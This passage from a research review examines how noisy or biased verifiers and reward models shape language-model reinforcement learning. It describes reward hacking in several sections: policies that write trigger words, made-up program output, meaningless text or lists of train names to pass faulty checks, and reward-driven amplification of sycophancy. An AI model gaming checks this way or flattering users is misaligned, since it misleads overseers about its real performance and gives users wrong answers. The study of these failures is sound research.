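The simplest difference is the training budget. A noisy verifier slows progress, so a run that stops after a fixed number of steps ends with lower performance than one with an accurate verifier, even if both would reach the same level with more training.

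When training includes a KL penalty, random errors change where it ends. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model, and training settles where this pull balances the push from the reward. Random errors lower J and add variance to the reward, so J/σ is always smaller than it would be with a perfect verifier. This weakens the push but not the pull, so the policy ends up closer to the starting model. Rad and colleagues' equations give the same result once they include the penalty.

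El Mansouri and colleagues prove this with a formula for the policy's accuracy after each update. Each update sets the odds of a correct answer to the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(J/(βσ)), where β is the strength of the penalty and σ is calculated from the policy before the update. If the starting model is right 10% of the time and β is 1, repeated updates bring accuracy to about 45% with a perfect verifier, 30% with the stricter verifier from the table above and 27% with the more lenient one, and further training would not raise it. If β is 0.25, accuracy settles at nearly 100% with the perfect verifier, 95% with the stricter one and just over 99% with the lenient one. Random errors therefore reduce accuracy much less when the penalty is weak. The lenient verifier now does better than the stricter one because the policy gets answers right for most of its training.

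El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. They also trained without clipping, a common safeguard that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often about 20%, in one round of updates. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the accuracy of the uncorrected noisy run by about 6 points, so the set-up may have caused part of the loss of accuracy.

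None of this explains why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a J of 0.4 while Qwen2.5-7B learned well at 0.2. The Llama model may simply be less stable in training. In Plesner and colleagues' programming experiments, its score fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training even with clean rewards, while Qwen3 8B lost less than 0.02. J describes only the verifier, so it doesn't account for such differences between policies.

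### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, the training program can compensate. Gupta and Joshi describe two methods. One of them, backward correction, needs both error rates. On average, the verifier gives a correct response a reward of 1 − FN and a wrong one a reward of FP. Subtracting FP from every reward and dividing by J turns these averages into 1 and 0, the values a perfect verifier would give. With the stricter verifier above, an acceptance becomes (1 − 0.1)/0.6, or 1.5, and a rejection becomes (0 − 0.1)/0.6, or −0.17.

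Each individual reward is still as unreliable as before, and the method breaks down as J approaches zero. With 45% errors of each kind, an acceptance would count as 5.5 and a rejection as −4.5, so individual mistakes would cause very large swings. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, the correction mainly strengthens the reward's push relative to the KL penalty. Random errors do lasting damage by changing that balance.

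A forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. Cai and colleagues estimated it during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected. In a test with artificial false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the policy trained with the correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it.

Gains with real verifiers were smaller. Cai and colleagues' corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled examples, and correcting for these errors added up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. In their tests with artificial noise, one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored higher with corrected rewards than with clean ones. They suggest that the noise may have had a regularising effect, making the model less likely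 to fit the training problems too closely.

Both methods assume that all correct responses are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong ones equally likely to be accepted, at least within a prompt or a known category. Zhu and Kang broke this assumption by using a model's own wrong answers as the reference answers, so the errors rewarded the mistakes that the policy was likely to make. The forward correction then failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels worked. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against false positives that a policy can exploit.

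### Why did random rewards seem to work?

When Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward ignores the response, so its J is zero and the model should learn nothing from it. Gupta and Joshi, who report these figures, add that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME exams, an American mathematics competition. Researchers have offered three explanations.

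Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which they think amplified the model's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code. Plesner and colleagues show algebraically how clipping can have an effect even when the reward carries no information. If each advantage is as likely to be positive as negative, the updates cancel on average while a token's probability stays within the clipping limits. Outside the limits, the average update moves the probability back towards them. With a limit of 20%, a token of probability 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, but a token of probability 0.9 can never reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08. Clipping therefore restrains rare choices more than common ones, which would strengthen a tendency the model already had. Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that this bias exists but calculate that it is too small to account for the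 gains. Rad and colleagues also used clipping with a Qwen model, and at a J of zero its accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had already seen the test problems, which is known as contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark built to be free of contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Contamination could also explain why the gains disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. Random rewards may have helped the model produce answers it had memorised.

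The remaining explanation is that the gains depend on how strong the model already is at the task. Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen's training data can't explain. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and logic. Both improved with random rewards on two kinds of task that suited them. Neither gained meaningfully on difficult logic problems, and Llama did not gain in mathematics. The paper concludes that the fit between model and task, not contamination alone, determines how well a model copes with noisy rewards. This describes when random rewards help but does less to explain how they help.

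The explanations can all be partly right. Contamination is the most convincing explanation for such a large gain on MATH-500, but it cannot explain Llama's gains on other tasks unless Llama had seen those tasks too. The studies also differ in prompts, clipping and models, so Gupta and Joshi treat the question as open.

The dispute affects how much the noise experiments can prove. Lv and colleagues' result at 40% flips came from a Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500, the same model family and benchmark as the spurious gains. If the reward had made no difference, the policy would also have improved at 50% flips. It did not, which is some reassurance.

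## When do mistakes make the trained model worse?

A verifier's mistakes do the most damage when it accepts, on many prompts, a kind of response that is easy to learn and usually contains a wrong answer. Training makes such responses more common, and the policy can end up worse than it was before training. Other systematic mistakes slow training down, stop it early or make no measurable difference.

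### Errors added on purpose

To compare kinds of error, Egashira and colleagues chose a task in which they could check every response perfectly and then add errors. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four responses to each question. The table shows each trained model's accuracy on 500 new questions.

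| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
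| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When a verifier rejected a common format, it did almost no lasting harm, because the policy stopped using that format. Even a verifier that rejected every response in English only delayed learning. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both then learned to do the sums. But if a verifier rejects every answer to questions on some subject, the policy can't avoid rejection by changing how it writes its answers, so it gets no useful signal from those questions.

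The systematic false positives did much more harm. When the verifier accepted answers that were roughly right, the policy soon gave such answers almost every time. By about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly everything, which left the policy nothing more to learn from. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau. The policy ends up better than before training but well short of what it would have reached with an accurate verifier.

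The plateaus may also overstate how much the training helped. The untrained Qwen model scores 20.6% when it samples at full randomness, but 53.3% at a lower temperature, which makes it choose its most likely words more often. Some of the rise to 64.3% with "Certainly" could therefore come from the policy becoming less random rather than better at arithmetic.

### Why "Certainly" gave a plateau and "python" a collapse

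The policy learned a whole way of answering that went with the rewarded word, rather than just adding the word to its usual response. When the word was "Certainly", it opened with the word and then worked through the sum step by step, mostly correctly. When the word was "python", it wrote a short program and made up the program's output, answering −33.054 for the sum above instead of the correct 79.637.

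In both cases the verifier ended up accepting almost every response, and learning stopped. By then, only one of the two policies was still doing arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the word or other feature that causes the false positive. They score each response with the perfect verifier, turn the scores into advantages within each group, and average the advantages of the responses that contain the trigger:

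*C*(*t*) = (1 / |*Sₜ*|) · Σ *A*\*(*yᵢ*), summed over the responses *yᵢ* in *Sₜ*

Here *Sₜ* is the set of responses containing trigger *t*, and *A*\* is the advantage under the perfect verifier. Suppose one response in a group of four is correct. The correct response has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If the trigger appears in the correct response and one wrong one, the trigger's conditional advantage in this group is +0.58. If it appears only in wrong responses, the value is −0.58. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than average.

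To test whether this measure predicts the outcome, Egashira and colleagues used three-word phrases from OLMo's own responses as triggers. They trained one model per phrase, using 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of responses before training.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Accuracy after training |
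|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, even when they were fairly rare, because the policy learned them along with correct working. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When the verifier rewarded "reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the policy kept repeating the prompt and gave no answer. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly faded away and did no harm.

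The phrase's frequency matters because, early in training, learning to use the phrase competes with learning to get the sum right. If the four responses to a question are independent, a phrase with a frequency of 5.9% appears in about 22% of groups, and one with a frequency of 12.8% appears in about 42%. In the remaining groups, the policy gains only by getting the sum right. Once it usually does, a phrase that guarantees acceptance adds very little reward.

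Gupta and Joshi say that the damage follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The four phrases don't fit a simple product, since both phrases with a positive conditional advantage lowered accuracy and one of those with a negative conditional advantage did not.

### Why the error rate and J did not predict this

When the trigger was the word "python", the policy lost nearly all the ability it had, although by the analysis of random errors it should have improved or, at worst, stayed the same. A verifier with a word as its trigger still accepts every correct answer, so J is 1 minus the false-positive rate. J therefore never falls below 0, and it starts close to 1 if the word is rare at first.

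That analysis assumes that error rates stay fixed and that all wrong responses are equally likely to pass. Here the false-positive rate climbed towards 100% as the policy learned the trigger. The policy also chooses between Python and ordinary working before it reaches an answer. At the start of training, a response that turns to Python always earns the reward, while ordinary working earns it only about one time in five. The update therefore favours Python at that choice, although it also favours correct answers.

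Egashira and colleagues halved the range of nearly correct answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the true value or only those below it. The new verifier made strictly fewer mistakes, with a lower false-positive rate and a higher J, but it trained a worse policy, especially with OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range pushed the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

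The damage also depends on how reliably a trigger works. When "python" got wrong answers accepted only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen model began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the error, probably because a correct answer always earns the reward. Once the policy is right more often than the trigger succeeds, using the trigger earns less on average than trying to answer correctly.

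### What a perfect verifier could repair

Even if a perfect verifier costs too much to use throughout training, it may be affordable for a small part of it. Egashira and colleagues tried switching to one at regular intervals. For the errors that caused plateaus, using it once every ten steps removed most of the damage, and training looked only delayed. For the "python" error, using it once every ten steps only slowed the collapse, but using it every second step prevented the collapse.

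In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger that causes the faulty verifier's error. It learned to combine the trigger with correct working, so the faulty verifier accepted every response and gave no training signal. All further learning came from the steps with the perfect verifier. If a developer later went back to using only the faulty verifier, the policy would still trigger its error.

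### Model judges with faults of their own

The verifier errors in the next experiments occurred naturally. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, first with only a rule-based answer checker, then with a small language model added to recheck answers the rules had rejected. Adding an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%.

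The gap did not close with more training, so the rule-based checker's false negatives did more than slow the policy's learning. Egashira and colleagues' policy could avoid a single unwanted format, but a policy that must give thousands of different answers cannot easily predict which form of each one the checker will accept.

Huang and colleagues next fine-tuned the rechecking model on about 20,000 examples of correct judgements to improve it. On a fixed set of responses that the rules had rejected, it then accepted 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But when they used it in training, the reward surged after about 450 steps while the policy's real performance, as judged independently by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text, which the fine-tuned model accepted.

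Someone looking only at the training reward would have thought the model had improved greatly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that even a complete record of training could not reveal such verifier errors without a separate source of information about which answers are correct.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on another mathematics collection and on general science questions. The table compares the rule-based checker alone with two fine-tuned rechecking models, the publicly available General-Verifier and their own. The figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they leave out the worst of the collapse.

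| Training problems | Benchmark | Rules alone | With General-Verifier | With their own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Six mathematics tests | 55.0% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | Six mathematics tests | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | GPQA-Diamond | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% |

On the science questions, the policy trained with their own model ended slightly below the untrained one, which scored 36.4%.

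A verifier can have serious faults that a particular policy never exploits. When Huang and colleagues submitted lone symbols as answers, the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted 23.6% of them. The policy trained with this verifier did not exploit the fault, perhaps because it was not capable enough to discover it. General-Verifier also accepted many nonsense answers in these tests, but it improved training on all three collections.

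Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning. One of these, xVerify-3B, accepted about 1% or fewer of the nonsense answers in the main categories they tested. During training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. One successful run does not show that the design prevented a collapse, because training with two verifiers that do write out their reasoning also avoided one.

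### A program that checked the wrong thing

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied the logic puzzles mentioned earlier, in which some policies listed labels instead of finding a rule. In each puzzle, some trains travel east and others west, and the policy must give a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks only whether the answer gets each train's direction right, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passes.

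Helff and colleagues detect such lists by renaming every train and car and running the same response again. A list of the old names then fails, while a real rule still works because it refers to features such as colour.

They used this test as the reward in a controlled experiment. Starting from the same version of OLMo-3-7B, they trained one policy with the original verifier and another with the verifier that renames the trains. For about 250 steps of the first run, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together. After that the reward kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second run had almost no gap. The two runs differed only in the verifier, so the result is good evidence that the weak check caused the listing.

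Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to existing models. The GPT-4 and Ministral models, which they believe were trained without reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, never answered with lists. GPT-5 Nano gave 368 lists and GPT-5 gave four. OLMo-3 32B gave none, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of this kind of reinforcement learning, gave 13. Across all models, 458 of the 498 lists were answers to the harder half of the puzzles. A model that can find the rule gains nothing by listing names, but when it can't solve a puzzle, a list may be the only way to earn the reward.

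The comparison between companies' models is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because Helff and colleagues had to guess how the closed models were trained and because those models differ in many other ways.

### Weak tests that did no measurable harm

False positives don't always have such effects. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps, using either the original leaky tests (about three per problem) or automatically generated ones (about 105 per problem). Zhang ran each version five times and preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question and the criterion for an answer before collecting the data.

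The policy trained with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the policy trained with the extra tests. On 292 problems that neither policy had trained on, the policy trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The 90% confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.42 points lower to 0.74 points higher, which is within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang set in advance.

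The extra reward came from wrong programs that the policy was already writing, and the weak tests did not make these mistakes more common. Throughout training, about 15% of accepted programs failed the extra tests. Zhang also sampled from untrained models on 11 of the problems where this happened most persistently. On nine of them, the typical wrong output was at least as common as after training, among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones.

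The mistakes also had nothing in common that the policy could learn. On the problem with the most confirmed wrong programs, all 55 were different. By contrast, in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, one word worked on every question. A program that misses an untested case in one problem doesn't help with the next. It must also pass the existing tests, so writing it is probably not much easier than writing a correct one.

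GRPO also did little to favor the wrong programs over correct ones, because it gives every accepted program in a group the same advantage. All the positive advantage goes to mistakes only when every accepted program is wrong. This happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, so the tests regularly rewarded mistakes, but the mistakes did not become more common.

The small gap is less reassuring than it looks. Training improved both policies by only about two points on average, so a gap of 0.75 points, which the data cannot rule out, would be around a third of the whole benefit. The extra tests also reject some correct programs, so the experiment compares two imperfect verifiers. Zhang found similar training patterns in two other small models, and doubling the training to 800 steps did not increase the errors. For one of those models, however, the test could easily have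 missed a modest increase.

### Wrong labels taken from the policy's own mistakes

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 mathematics problems, using the model's own wrong answers as the answer key. The resulting policy scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained with correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems. It did about as well as a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

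The policy earned 149% more reward with the wrong answers than with the right ones, because the answer key contained mistakes it already tended to make. Its responses became shorter and less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training strengthens an existing mistake and makes the policy less likely to explore alternatives. When allowed several attempts at each problem, the trained policy scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

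Such labels are likely to be worse than random errors because they cause the same mistake on every attempt. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 50% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and gives other wrong answers 20% of the time. If the answer key lists that particular wrong answer, the verifier rejects every correct response and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, so J on that question is −0.6. If random errors flipped 40% of individual verdicts instead, J would be 0.2, and correct answers would still receive more reward on average than wrong ones.

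Zhu and Kang did not test random flips, so their experiments do not show that wrong labels do more harm than random flips at the same error rate. A comparison with another study suggests the opposite. Zhu and Kang's policy lost about 3 points on MATH-500 when half of the labels were wrong, but when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on half of the questions, their policy did not learn at all. The two results are not directly comparable, because a flip rewards every wrong answer to a question while a wrong label rewards only one, and the studies used different models and training methods.

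Random labels did more damage than the model's own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as the answer key, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This may be because the policy occasionally matched one of these numbers by chance, and GRPO reinforces a response especially strongly when it is the only one accepted in its group.

Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes made by people. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples.

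### When does a policy exploit an error?

A verifier's mistake affects a policy only if the policy produces the output that triggers it. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the error that ruined the other models had no effect on it. Chance also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that Li and colleagues trained ten policies against the same kind of model judge, and five collapsed, mostly after learning to give empty answers. Longer training gives a policy more opportunities to trigger a mistake. In both Huang and colleagues' and Helff and colleagues' experiments, the reward seemed sound for hundreds of steps before it stopped tracking real performance.

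The trigger must also earn more reward than an honest attempt. This is most likely on hard problems, where honest attempts usually fail, which fits the concentration of lists in the harder puzzles. It also explains why an unreliable trigger lost its advantage as the policy got better at arithmetic.

Finally, the same trick probably has to work on many prompts. Single words, meaningless text and lists of names work on many prompts, but the wrong programs in Zhang's study did not. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by varying only how many problems share a loophole. Zhang's models were also smaller than those in the studies that found exploitation, and were trained on different tasks, which might explain part of the difference.

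Whether an exploited error leads to a plateau or a collapse depends on what else the policy learns with the trigger. The evidence for this is good within one arithmetic task, where Egashira and colleagues saw the same outcomes with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But they chose the triggers themselves, and computing a conditional advantage requires a perfect verifier, or at least a trustworthy sample of verdicts. The studies of natural faults mostly used policies with 7 billion parameters or fewer, often with only one run per verifier. They show that exploitation happens, but not how often it would happen with much larger models. A stronger policy would gain less from exploiting a fault on problems it can solve, but it might also find faults that a weaker one missed.

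## Which way does a biased reward model push the model it trains?

Many reward models score responses slightly higher for an irrelevant feature, such as length or a confident tone. Training usually makes that feature more common, but the direction of the change also depends on which responses the policy already writes and how strongly training optimises for reward.

### A bonus for length

Suppose a policy writes four kinds of response to a question equally often: short and correct, long and correct, short and wrong, and long and wrong. True quality is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, but the reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any long response. The table shows the effect of steering with this score. The training rows use the earlier formula for a policy trained with a KL penalty of strength *β*.

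| Steering | Correct responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Training, *β* = 1 | 73% | 62% |
| Training, *β* = 0.25 | 98% | 88% |
| Best of 8 | 99.6% | 90% |

The policy becomes more accurate and more long-winded at the same time, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the bias.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule. When training pushes only weakly, the change in how common a feature is equals 1/*β* times the covariance between the feature and the reward, measured on the starting policy's responses. The covariance is positive if responses with the feature score above average. In the length example it has two parts:

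Cov(long, reward) = Cov(long, quality) + *b* · *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *b* is the bonus and *p* is the share of responses that are long. The first part would remain with an unbiased reward model, and it is positive if longer answers really are better. The second part is the bias, which is zero if the policy always or never writes long responses, because there are then no responses of the other length to compare with.

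The two parts can have opposite signs. If 80% of the short responses and 20% of the long ones were correct, the first part would be −0.15 and the second +0.125. With *β* = 1, the share of long responses would fall slightly, from 50% to 48%, despite the bonus. With *β* = 0.25, it would rise to 66%, because strong training favours the highest-scoring responses, which are the few that are both long and correct. Shapira and colleagues also note that the direction can reverse as optimization pressure grows.

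Even a tiny bonus can have a large effect. If the bonus were only 0.01, best-of-8 would still return a long response 90% of the time, because long correct responses would rank first. GRPO is also sensitive to small bonuses because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight responses to an easy question are correct and four are long, a bonus of 0.01 gives the long ones an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. With an answer checker, all eight would have an advantage of zero.

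The policy may pick up only part of the reward model's bias. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), researchers trained reward models to prefer a certain kind of response whenever a document in the prompt contained a trigger. On two datasets, the trigger raised the reward for such responses by 0.48 and 0.53, but its effect on the trained policies' behaviour was only about 0.08 and 0.12. That is roughly a fifth as large, though the comparison is imprecise because reward scores and behaviour may not be measured on the same scale.

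A learned preference can also spread to prompts outside the training set. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on mathematics questions in which an answer's position was tied to the reward. Several of them then chose option A more often on general-knowledge questions.

### Length and flattery

*Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, is a well-known bias, as is length. Shapira and colleagues' rule predicts that, under weak pressure, sycophancy will increase if the reward model scores agreement higher on average than correction when the user is wrong. They trace such gaps in score to human raters who favour agreement, and argue that training amplifies the bias but does not create it. In their experiments, the gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they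 tried. A policy that almost never gives in to the user should change little, just as the length bonus has no effect on a policy that never writes long responses.

In one test in *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave five open reward models pairs of responses in which the one humans preferred was at a disadvantage in style. The models chose the preferred response in 20.3%, 22.9%, 34.1%, 36.2% and 50.7% of pairs, so four did worse than chance. The pairs were selected for this difficulty, and the models would do better on ordinary ones.

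Liu and colleagues then reduced the bias without retraining. A reward model of this kind turns a response into a list of numbers and scores it with a weighted sum of those numbers. They found the combinations of numbers that vary with length, confidence, sycophancy and similar features, and adjusted the weights so that the score depends less on them. This raised the weakest model's accuracy on the style test from 20.3% to about 56%.

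They also used that model, before and after the edit, to steer two small policies with best-of-n and GRPO. With the edited version, the policies' responses were less wordy and less sycophantic, and of comparable quality. Only the reward model changed, so this is good evidence that its bias affected the policies. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, evaluated the responses, and its own biases could affect the size of the difference.

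Reward models that score individual reasoning steps can also favour style. Gupta and Joshi report that after a policy was trained against one such model with GRPO, rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward.

### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the original model's values survive this training. They studied ten highly ranked open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

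Each reward model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The words came from two dictionaries that psychologists use to study values. One, called the Big Two, covers *agency*, or individual achievement ("success", "freedom"), and *communion*, or relationships with others ("love", "friends"). The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

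The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt was about the worst thing instead, which suggests that the scores reflected the words' meaning and not just a bias toward certain words. The result was less clear for the second dictionary, where only care showed a significant reversal.

Both the Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, but the gap was wider for the Gemma-based models. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

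These ten models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more from another dataset. Even that was not enough for a reward model built on Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did.

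The base models showed the same split before any reward training. Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively high probabilities to agency words, and Gemma 2 2B did the same for communion words, in both the chat versions and the versions trained only to predict text. To compare more models, Christian and colleagues solved the KL-penalty formula for the reward that would turn one model into another. Apart from scale and a constant for each prompt, this reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities. They weighted it by how likely the two models were to write each word, so that very rare words would not dominate. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma with a Llama model, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". The gap generally grew with model size.

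Christian and colleagues did not train a policy with any of these reward models. They infer that the bias will carry over to a policy because training favours the highest-scoring responses. That is plausible, given that Liu and colleagues found that style biases carry over, but a preference that shows up in one-word answers might matter little in a long response with many other qualities to score. Christian and colleagues also cite Murthy and colleagues (2026), who found that differences between base models narrow during RLHF but do not disappear. That result cannot isolate the reward model's effect, because the policies started out different. A direct test would train the same policy against two reward models that differ only in their base model.

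If the bias carries over, using one model family for both the policy and the reward model could make the bias harder to remove. The KL penalty would hold the policy near its original values, and the reward model would favour those same values.

### Uneven rejections across languages

A verifier can also reject correct answers more often in one language than in another. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, had three models answer 80 mathematics problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, eight times each. They checked the answers with a strict verifier that required an exact match and another that recognised equivalent forms. The table shows the share of correct answers that the strict verifier rejected. Zhou and colleagues call the gap between the highest and lowest rates the *verifier language bias*.

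| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese | Verifier language bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% | 23.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% | 56.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% | 25.8 points |

The strict verifier accepted no wrong answers, but it rejected correct ones, mostly because of one formatting habit per model. In Japanese, for example, Qwen3-8B tended to put its answers in angle brackets, which accounted for 307 of its 308 wrongly rejected answers. In a separate test on 20 problems, a prompt that asked for a plain number almost eliminated the bias.

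A fixed test would have missed the bias. When Zhou and colleagues applied the same set of rewrites to answers in each language, the verifier's error rates across languages were within a percentage point of each other. The bias appeared only when the verifier checked answers that reflected a particular model's habits.

Zhou and colleagues argue that training with this verifier would suppress correct reasoning in Japanese. But training compares a correct Japanese answer in brackets only with other answers to the same Japanese question, so the policy might just drop the brackets, as Egashira and colleagues' policies dropped a rejected format. Learning would still be slower on questions where the verifier rejected every answer.

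The effect of the language bias on training remains unknown because Zhou and colleagues did not train a comparison policy with a repaired verifier. After GRPO training with the strict verifier, accuracy on 17 test prompts rose from 64.7% to 73.5%, or from 44 to 50 correct answers out of 68. Accuracy rose in all three languages, and in Japanese it rose from 75.0% to 87.5%. The gap between languages in the share of all answers misjudged also widened, from 41.7 to 50.0 points, but this can happen because there are more correct answers to reject.

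### Biases added to a judge

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good response, and have a judge model decide which criteria each response meets. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge's scores to see how a policy finds them. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using the ordinary judge's score as the reward and adding 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature.

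They trained one policy for each combination of four features and two datasets. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the biased score had diverged from the ordinary one and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

| Rewarded feature | Instruction following | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases that bless the reader | Not exploited | Step 68 |
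| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A specific output format | Step 301 | Not exploited |

Within each dataset, the policy first exploited the features more closely associated with good responses. Wang and colleagues measured this association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if a feature is more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. The ratio was about 1.0 for the blessings on medical questions, which the policy exploited by step 68, and between 0.5 and 0.6 for self-praise, which it took more than 450 steps to exploit. This fits the covariance rule, since a feature that tends to appear in worse responses loses part of its bonus. It also resembles Egashira and colleagues' finding about triggers in arithmetic. But there are only six cases, each from a single run at this bonus size.

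Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never exploited the other two combinations because it rarely produced the feature on those tasks. Longer training might have led it to exploit them. The format was also harder to produce than the other features. When told to use it, the policy did so correctly only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others, and its use of the format grew more slowly once exploitation began.

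The damage also varied by bias and by test. On a separate instruction-following test, the untrained model scored 31.7 and a policy trained without an added bias scored 33.3. Rewarding specific words or the format lowered the score to 27.3, and rewarding self-praise lowered it to 23.7. On medical questions, the self-praising policy scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model, but the policies rewarded for specific words or blessings scored slightly higher than the untrained model.

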